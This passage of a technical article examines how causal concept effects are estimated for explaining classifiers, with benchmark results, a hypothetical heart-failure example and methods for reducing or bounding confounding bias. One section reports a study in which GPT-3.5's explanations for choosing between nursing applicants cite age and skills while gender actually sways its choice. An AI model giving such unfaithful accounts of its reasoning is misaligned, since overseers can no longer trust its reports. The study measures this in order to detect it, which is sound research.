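| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on a pretrained network | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, which erases a concept from the activations (diseases only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

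None of the eight methods tested on LIBERTy is an S-learner. The closest is matching on concept labels, which is similar to the baseline in CEBaB and, like an S-learner, holds the other concepts fixed. For BERT in CEBaB, that baseline and the S-learner had nearly the same mean error across the three distances (0.62 and 0.64 with five classes, 0.52 and 0.53 with three). An S-learner might therefore score around 0.45 on LIBERTy, though nobody seems to have checked. Part of that error would remain even with unlimited data, because any method that holds the other concepts fixed misses the indirect effects.

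The top-ranked method measures similarity with a fine-tuned DeBERTa network, and DeBERTa is also one of the five models to explain. This gives the method an advantage that may not carry over to other models. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where matching on concept probabilities had an error of 0.52.

The poor result for counterfactuals written by a language model is the most surprising, given how well GPT-3 did on CEBaB's restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues think language models do well on CEBaB because they edit text much as people do. It may matter as much that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the counterfactuals here, had no way to know the invented equations, so it couldn't work out that changing this nurse's gender should move her to another department.

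Better prompts did not obviously fix this. Toker and colleagues say the best prompt told Gemini which concepts to keep and which might respond to the change. But in their results on job applicants, that prompt had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt they call "Fix All". Despite its name, the printed version of "Fix All" lists all the concepts and says that some may need adjusting, so the comparison doesn't show whether holding everything fixed helps.

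### Direct effects in a language model's answers

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses concept effects to check whether the reasons language models give for their answers are the ones that influenced those answers. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and picks the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swap the genders and change nothing else, it picks the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mention age, skills and character but never gender.

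They define the effect of a concept as the change in the model's answers when that concept changes and the rest of the question stays the same, which makes it a direct effect. They do not estimate a separate total effect. They assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, which would make the two effects equal. The assumption is reasonable when swapping genders in a short question. It would be strained if the question said that the older applicant had thirty years' experience, because no 26-year-old could have that.

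The direct effect suits their purpose because whether the model used gender depends on how it responds to the words in its input. A total effect would also include its response to anything that changed along with gender.

To measure the size of an effect, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the swap of genders it is

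0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The measure has no sign, so it shows that gender mattered but not whom it favoured. For each question, the concepts' effects are then correlated with how often the explanations cite each concept. A high correlation means the stated reasons match the real ones.

A second language model writes the changed questions. Toker and colleagues scored such texts against total effects in LIBERTy, so its results are a weaker objection to this method than they may seem. But the model might still change something other than the intended concept, and the method would then attribute the effect of that change to the wrong concept.

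Matton and colleagues also shrink their estimates. To avoid sampling many answers to every question, they fit one statistical model to the whole dataset and assume that concepts of the same kind, such as demographic ones, have effects of similar size. This makes the estimates less noisy but pulls an unusually large effect towards the rest of its group, much as a penalty shrinks effects in an S-learner.

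### When the model and the outcome disagree

CEBaB offers an unusual chance to compare a classifier with the outcome it predicts, because readers rated the rewritten reviews too. Abraham and colleagues report the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Readers' ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
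| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

They call the two sets of figures well aligned, which is accurate for food and noise but overstates the agreement for the other two concepts. BERT's response to service is 45% larger than the readers', though some of the gap could arise because the two columns may not cover exactly the same reviews. A perfect explanation of BERT would put the effect of good service at 1.42 stars. Its error would be zero, but it would overstate the effect on readers by almost half a star. Even the readers' figure measures the effect on people who read a review, not on the diner who wrote it.

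The invented worlds in LIBERTy allow the same comparison because their equations determine both the text and the outcome. For job applicants, work experience has a larger true effect on the grade than certificates do (0.87 against 0.60, summing absolute changes across the grades). The fine-tuned DeBERTa reverses this order, with effects of 0.29 for experience and 0.73 for certificates. It is also one of the models that the best matching method explained most accurately, with an error of 0.19. An accurate explanation of this model therefore gives the wrong order for the two concepts' true effects on the grade.

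In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms. Toker and colleagues leave the true effects of the symptoms blank because interventions on symptoms don't affect the disease, but that means the true effects are zero. GPT-4o's diagnosis shifts by 0.88 on the same scale when sensitivity to light changes. This is sensible for a diagnostic model, but treating a patient's sensitivity to light would not cure the migraine. Toker and colleagues say they don't aim to estimate real-world effects.

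A concept bottleneck model could do even better on a test like this. Suppose the concept predictor at the heart-failure hospital never makes a mistake, and someone retouches each film to remove the effusion. The prediction then changes by 0.34, exactly as it does under a concept edit. The edit's error on this benchmark would be zero, even though draining the fluid lowers the risk of death by only 0.10.

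## Ways to reduce or bound the bias

At the heart-failure hospital, editing the effusion concept changes the predicted risk by 0.34, while draining the fluid would change the real risk by 0.10. The records alone can't correct this difference. Each remedy needs either new data or a new assumption to replace ignorability.

### Recording the missing causes

The simplest remedy is to add heart failure to the concept list. Its values can come from a blood test or a diagnosis in the patient's notes as well as from the film, because the outcome predictor only needs a number. A developer could ask doctors what makes fluid collect and what kills these patients, and record whatever appears in both answers. The method still assumes ignorability, but the assumption is more plausible because it only has to hold among patients who match on a longer list of concepts.

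The record has to be accurate. The edit's estimate falls to 0.10 with exact values, but only to 0.13 when the values for 2% of patients contain random errors, and to 0.21 when 10% do.

Adding concepts to the list can also make the estimate worse. Adding the chest-surgery concept raised it to 0.364, and adding a consequence of the effusion would remove part of the effect. The developer therefore has to know how each candidate concept relates to the effusion.

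A more flexible model that passes extra information from the image to the outcome predictor may not make up for a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three such designs on their cartoon robots, with foot shape missing from the concept list. Even after perfect corrections of the listed concepts, none was more accurate than an ordinary neural network. In one design the extra information did include foot shape, but in a form that the outcome predictor couldn't use for robot types absent from its training data.

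### Adjusting for the image itself

If nobody has recorded heart failure but the film shows signs of it, the film might substitute for the missing record. A developer can run a pretrained network on the film and give the resulting embedding (a list of numbers) to the outcome predictor alongside the concepts. This assumes ignorability given both the concepts and the embedding, instead of given the concepts alone.

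Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) studied this approach for ordinary treatments in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*. One of their examples is the size of a kidney stone, which doctors read from images and which affects both the choice of treatment and the result. They require the image to be taken before the treatment, and the embedding to keep enough information that adjusting for it gives the same average outcomes as adjusting for the full image.

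If the embedding loses information, the resulting bias in the average effect is

E[(g* − g_φ)(α* − α_φ)]

as Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) show in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*. Here g* is the average outcome given the treatment and the full image, and g_φ is the same average given the treatment and the embedding. The α terms are the weights that balance treated and untreated cases, which depend on the propensity score. Because the bias is a product, an embedding that preserves the propensity score causes no bias, however badly it predicts death. Halving both errors cuts the largest possible bias to a quarter. But an analyst can't measure either error without learning from the full image, which the embedding was supposed to make unnecessary.

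A concept edit has an additional problem, because the treatment is itself visible in the film. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a way to separate a concept from the rest of a text or image:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in the concept, such as a respectful and a curt version of the same letter.
2. Run a pretrained network on both versions and subtract their activations. Find the few directions along which most of these differences lie.
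3. Split the activations of every text in the study into the position along those directions, z, and the remainder, r.
4. Predict both the outcome and z from r and the recorded covariates, then regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of z.

Step 4 is double machine learning, which uses the same kind of residuals as the R-learner. Its version of ignorability is that z is as good as random among cases with the same r and covariates. Sood offers the method as a framework and reports no experiments. The framework includes checks that can end the analysis early, such as whether two halves of the pairs give the same directions.

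Removing a direction from the activations doesn't necessarily remove the concept. Suppose r still predicts the effusion with 99% accuracy but carries no information about heart failure. The comparison then depends on the 1% of patients for whom that prediction is wrong. The estimate is still 0.34, but its standard error is about five times larger. A more informative embedding can therefore make the estimate worse, and if r predicts the effusion perfectly, positivity fails.

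The remainder may also contain effects of the concept. At the hospital where fluid makes lungs collapse, an embedding that encodes the collapsed lung would give an estimate of 0.20 instead of the total effect of 0.38. Sood acknowledges this and adds that adjusting for r can create bias if hidden factors influence both z and r.

An earlier film of the same patient, taken before the fluid collected, would avoid most of these problems. It can't show the effusion or its effects, but it may show an enlarged heart. The developer would take the concept from the current film and the embedding from the earlier one. The earlier embedding would still leave out any common cause that the earlier film doesn't show, and many patients won't have an earlier film.

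The choice of model also matters. Schulte and colleagues point out that a network's embedding is arbitrary up to rotation, because later layers can undo any rotation. If the risk depends on a single coordinate, a 45-degree rotation makes it depend on two. The lasso assumes that only a few coordinates matter, and decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so neither suits embeddings well. Schulte and colleagues argue that neural networks are largely insensitive to such rotations.

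### Pseudo-concepts

Gao and Chen designed MCCE, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer, for text classifiers when some concepts have no labels. It also uses an embedding, but first removes everything that the observed concepts can predict:

1. Take a vector H for each text from the last hidden layer of a language model.
2. Regress H on the observed concepts and keep the residuals, which are the pseudo-concepts. They are orthogonal to the observed concepts, meaning that the product of any pseudo-concept and any observed concept sums to zero over the training data.
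3. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the observed concepts and the pseudo-concepts.
4. Change an observed concept, compute the new prediction, and subtract the classifier's actual output on the original text.

The method assumes that H contains all the information about the missing concepts and that the classifier's output is linear in the complete set of concepts. Gao and Chen tested it on CEBaB, the restaurant reviews that people rewrote. These are the straight-line errors, where lower is better:

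| Classifier | Hidden concepts | S-learner | MCCE | Causal Proxy Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

MCCE did about as well as the Causal Proxy Model without needing human rewrites for training. It also outperformed the S-learner, and Gao and Chen conclude from this that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from the missing concepts.

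The formulas suggest another explanation, though it is not a published finding and nobody appears to have tested it. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, adding regressors changes a concept's least-squares coefficient only if they help predict that concept. The pseudo-concepts can't do this because they are orthogonal to the observed concepts, so adding them leaves the coefficients and any confounding bias unchanged.

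Write b for the coefficient of the edited concept, Δ for the change in its value, F(x) for the linear model's prediction on the original text and N(x) for the classifier's actual output. If the pseudo-concepts keep their values during the edit, the estimated effect is

b·Δ + F(x) − N(x)

The first term is the same with and without pseudo-concepts. Only the fitting error, F(x) − N(x), can shrink.

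The heart-failure numbers illustrate this. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.1 + 0.1·C + 0.4·U, where C and U are as common as effusion and heart failure were, and U is unlabeled. The true effect of removing C is −0.10. A regression on C alone predicts 0.18 when C is absent. For a text with both C and U, the classifier's output is 0.60, so the S-learner as Gao and Chen define it gives 0.18 − 0.60 = −0.42. For a text with only C, it gives 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02. The absolute errors are 0.32 and 0.08. Because 80% of the texts with C also have U, the average is 0.27.

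If H reveals U, MCCE fits the classifier's output perfectly and gives −0.34 for every text, an error of 0.24. This improves on 0.27, but all the confounding bias remains. An ordinary S-learner, which subtracts its own prediction, also gives −0.34.

The published errors fit this explanation. Hiding a second concept raised the S-learner's error for BERT by 0.19 but MCCE's by only 0.03, which is expected if H is enough to nearly reproduce the classifier's output. Comparing MCCE with an S-learner that subtracts its own prediction would show how much of the gain comes from the fitting error.

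Two reservations apply. The theorem is exact for least squares, but the S-learner in the experiments was a logistic regression, so the coefficients may have differed somewhat. Gao and Chen's formula for the edit also allows the pseudo-concepts to be recomputed from the edited concept while H stays fixed. In the example, that would give the correct −0.10. It would also amount to adjusting for H itself, which contains the edited concept as well as the missing ones.

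### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that shifts the concept, has no connection with the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the concept. Recent chest surgery met these conditions at the heart-failure hospital. Surgery raises the chance of an effusion from 0.35 to 0.65 and the risk of death from 0.335 to 0.365. Two-stage regression first predicts the effusion from surgery and then regresses death on the prediction, which gives

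(0.365 − 0.335)/(0.65 − 0.35) = 0.10

Using the variable as an instrument removes the bias that it increased when included as an extra concept. The method depends on surgery having no other effect on survival. If the operation itself added just 0.02 to the risk of death, the estimate would be 0.05/0.30 = 0.17.

Bahadori and Heckerman borrowed this technique for concept bottleneck models, but used the outcome label as the instrument. In their causal graph, the label causes the concepts and the concepts cause the image. The hidden variable that distorts both the image and the concept labels could be the light in a photograph. Their procedure is to

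1. replace each concept label with its average among cases with the same outcome label,
2. train a network to predict these averages from the image, and
3. train the outcome predictor on the network's predictions.

The averages are free of the distortion, up to a constant, if the hidden variable is independent of the outcome label.

The method brought the estimated concepts closer to the true ones on simulated data. On the bird photographs, the model's top five guesses included the true species 49.3% of the time with the method and 39.5% without it. The correlation between concepts predicted from the image and from the species also rose, from 0.41 to 0.51, but this is weaker evidence because the method trains the network to predict species averages. One photograph shows why the averages can help. An annotator had marked a Pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, probably because of reflections,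 while the species average was 0.12 and the new model predicted 0.11.

This corrects bad labels but doesn't remove confounding between a concept and the outcome. At the heart-failure hospital, 74% of the patients who died had an effusion, as did 37% of the survivors. Step 1 would therefore replace every effusion label with 0.74 or 0.37, depending only on whether the patient died. Moving the new concept from 0.37 to 0.74 would take the predicted risk from 0 to 1, because the new concept is the risk of death on a different scale.

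### Adding randomised data

Doctors at the heart-failure hospital could ensure ignorability by draining the fluid from a random half of the patients with effusions. Over many patients, 52% of the undrained group and 42% of the drained group would die, so the trial would give the correct effect of 0.10 if the procedure itself is harmless.

But trials are often small. With 25 patients in each group, a 95% confidence interval would typically be 0.10 ± 0.28, which doesn't exclude the edit's estimate of 0.34. A small trial also can't show how the effect varies with the other concepts. Researchers therefore combine trials with larger sets of ordinary records.

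Aloui and colleagues do this using only the outcomes from the trial, which helps when privacy rules or old files keep the patients' characteristics out of reach. They generate an artificial confounder from random noise and train a network to predict both potential outcomes from the recorded covariates and this confounder. The network has to fit the ordinary records while satisfying two constraints:

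- Its predicted potential outcomes should have the same distribution as the outcomes in the trial.
- Its average predictions should match the trial outcomes when both are weighted by any function of the covariates.

The method replaces ignorability with the assumption that the trial and the records cover the same population. A trial of drainage wouldn't meet this assumption exactly, because it would enrol only patients with an effusion.

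Aloui and colleagues tested the method on data about school class sizes, HIV drugs and job training. Its typical error in estimating effects was 0.36, 0.52 and 0.08 respectively, compared with 2.66, 1.08 and 0.85 for a model that ignored the trial. The best competing method, which also had the covariates from the trial, had errors of 0.38, 0.27 and 0.21. Three versions of a correction that Kallus and colleagues proposed did worse than the model that ignored the trial, which Aloui and colleagues attribute to the high variance of the correction's weights. They created the confounding themselves by dropping cases according to their outcomes, so the results may not carry over to naturally occurring confounders.

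The method's theoretical guarantees are limited. More than one solution can satisfy the first constraint, and some are wrong. Because the trial outcomes come without covariates, only a model that predicts the trial's average for everybody could satisfy the second constraint exactly. In practice, the method balances that constraint against the fit to the records. Aloui and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average error of each predicted potential outcome, but the bound is never smaller than the outcome's standard deviation, which is almost 0.5 for death at the heart-failure hospital.

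### Limiting the strength of the confounder

When nobody can measure the confounder or run a trial, an analyst can still assume a limit on its strength and work out which effects remain possible. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits how far a hidden cause can shift the odds of treatment. If e(x) is the propensity score given the recorded covariates and e(x, u) is the propensity score given the hidden cause as well, the model assumes that

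1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more. At the heart-failure hospital, half of the patients have an effusion, so the overall odds of an effusion are 1. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 with heart failure and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 without it, so the true Λ is 4.

The calculation for Λ = 2 goes as follows. To find the largest possible effect, we need the highest possible death rate if everybody had an effusion. Half of the patients do have one, and 52% of them die. For the other half, the model lets us reweight the patients with effusions by factors between 1/2 and 2, as long as the weights average 1. The worst case gives a weight of 2 to a third of them, all of whom died, and 1/2 to the rest:

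2 × 0.333 + 0.5 × (0.52 − 0.333) = 0.76

The highest possible death rate with an effusion is therefore 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.64.

Next, we need the lowest possible death rate if nobody had an effusion. The half without one die at a rate of 0.18. The lowest possible rate for the other half is 0.09, which we get by giving every death a weight of 1/2. The average is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135, so the largest possible effect is 0.64 − 0.135 = 0.505.

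The smallest possible effect comes from reversing the two cases. The death rate with an effusion is then 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.39 and the rate without one is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.27, a difference of 0.12.

| Limit Λ | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| No limit | −0.33 | 0.67 |

The true effect of 0.10 lies outside the ranges for 1.5 and 2, because those limits are too low for this hospital. At the true strength, the range includes both the true effect and zero, so the records can't even show that the fluid is harmful.

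The choice of Λ is therefore crucial, but the data don't determine it. *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to approach the choice. One is to drop a recorded covariate, find the Λ that corresponds to its absence, and judge whether a hidden cause could be as important. The other is to find the Λ at which the conclusion would change. Here the range first includes zero at a Λ of about 2.9, so a doctor can ask whether some unrecorded condition could multiply or divide the odds of an effusion by that much, as heart failure does.

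The range at Λ = 4 is wide partly because the model doesn't limit the confounder's effect on the outcome. The omitted-variable formula limits both that effect and the confounder's link to the treatment. With the true strengths of both links for heart failure, it gives 0.34 ± 0.24, or 0.10 to 0.58. This range excludes zero, but the formula requires a second judgment about an unmeasured confounder. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues calibrate such limits for products that have both photographs and descriptions by deleting one of the two and measuring the resulting errors. A hospital could calibrate its limits similarly by deleting a recorded concept.

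### Bounds for each combination of concepts

The calculation above has no other concepts to hold fixed. With several concepts, the range differs from one combination to another, and many combinations have too few patients for a separate calculation. The B-Learner is a meta-learner that estimates the upper and lower limits as functions of the covariates. For the upper limit, it works in three steps:

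1. On one part of the data, fit models of the propensity score, the relevant quantiles of the outcome, and the worst-case averages (0.76 and 0.09 in the example).
2. For every case in the rest of the data, fill in the missing potential outcome with its worst-case average, and correct for the models' errors using the propensity score. Swap the two parts and repeat.
3. Regress the resulting values on the covariates.

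The lower limit works the same way with the cases reversed. When Λ = 1, the procedure reduces to the DR-learner.

Oprescu and colleagues prove that errors in the quantile estimates tend to make the limits too wide rather than too narrow. They also prove that the limits become as tight as the assumptions allow if the quantile estimates are accurate and either the propensity score or the worst-case averages are too. Both guarantees hold only if the chosen Λ is large enough. In their simulations, with a few hundred cases, the method performed almost as well as it would with the true values for step 1.

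They also applied the method to 9,915 Americans to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace pension plan, affects savings. Earlier studies that assumed ignorability had often found a strong positive effect. With Λ at about 1.8, roughly half of the individual lower limits were already below zero.

In another test, the model recommended a treatment only if the range for the treatment's effect excluded zero, and otherwise left the decision to an expert. A concept bottleneck model could follow the same rule and show a range next to each edit's result. At the heart-failure hospital, with Λ set to 4, it would leave the decision about the drain to the doctor.
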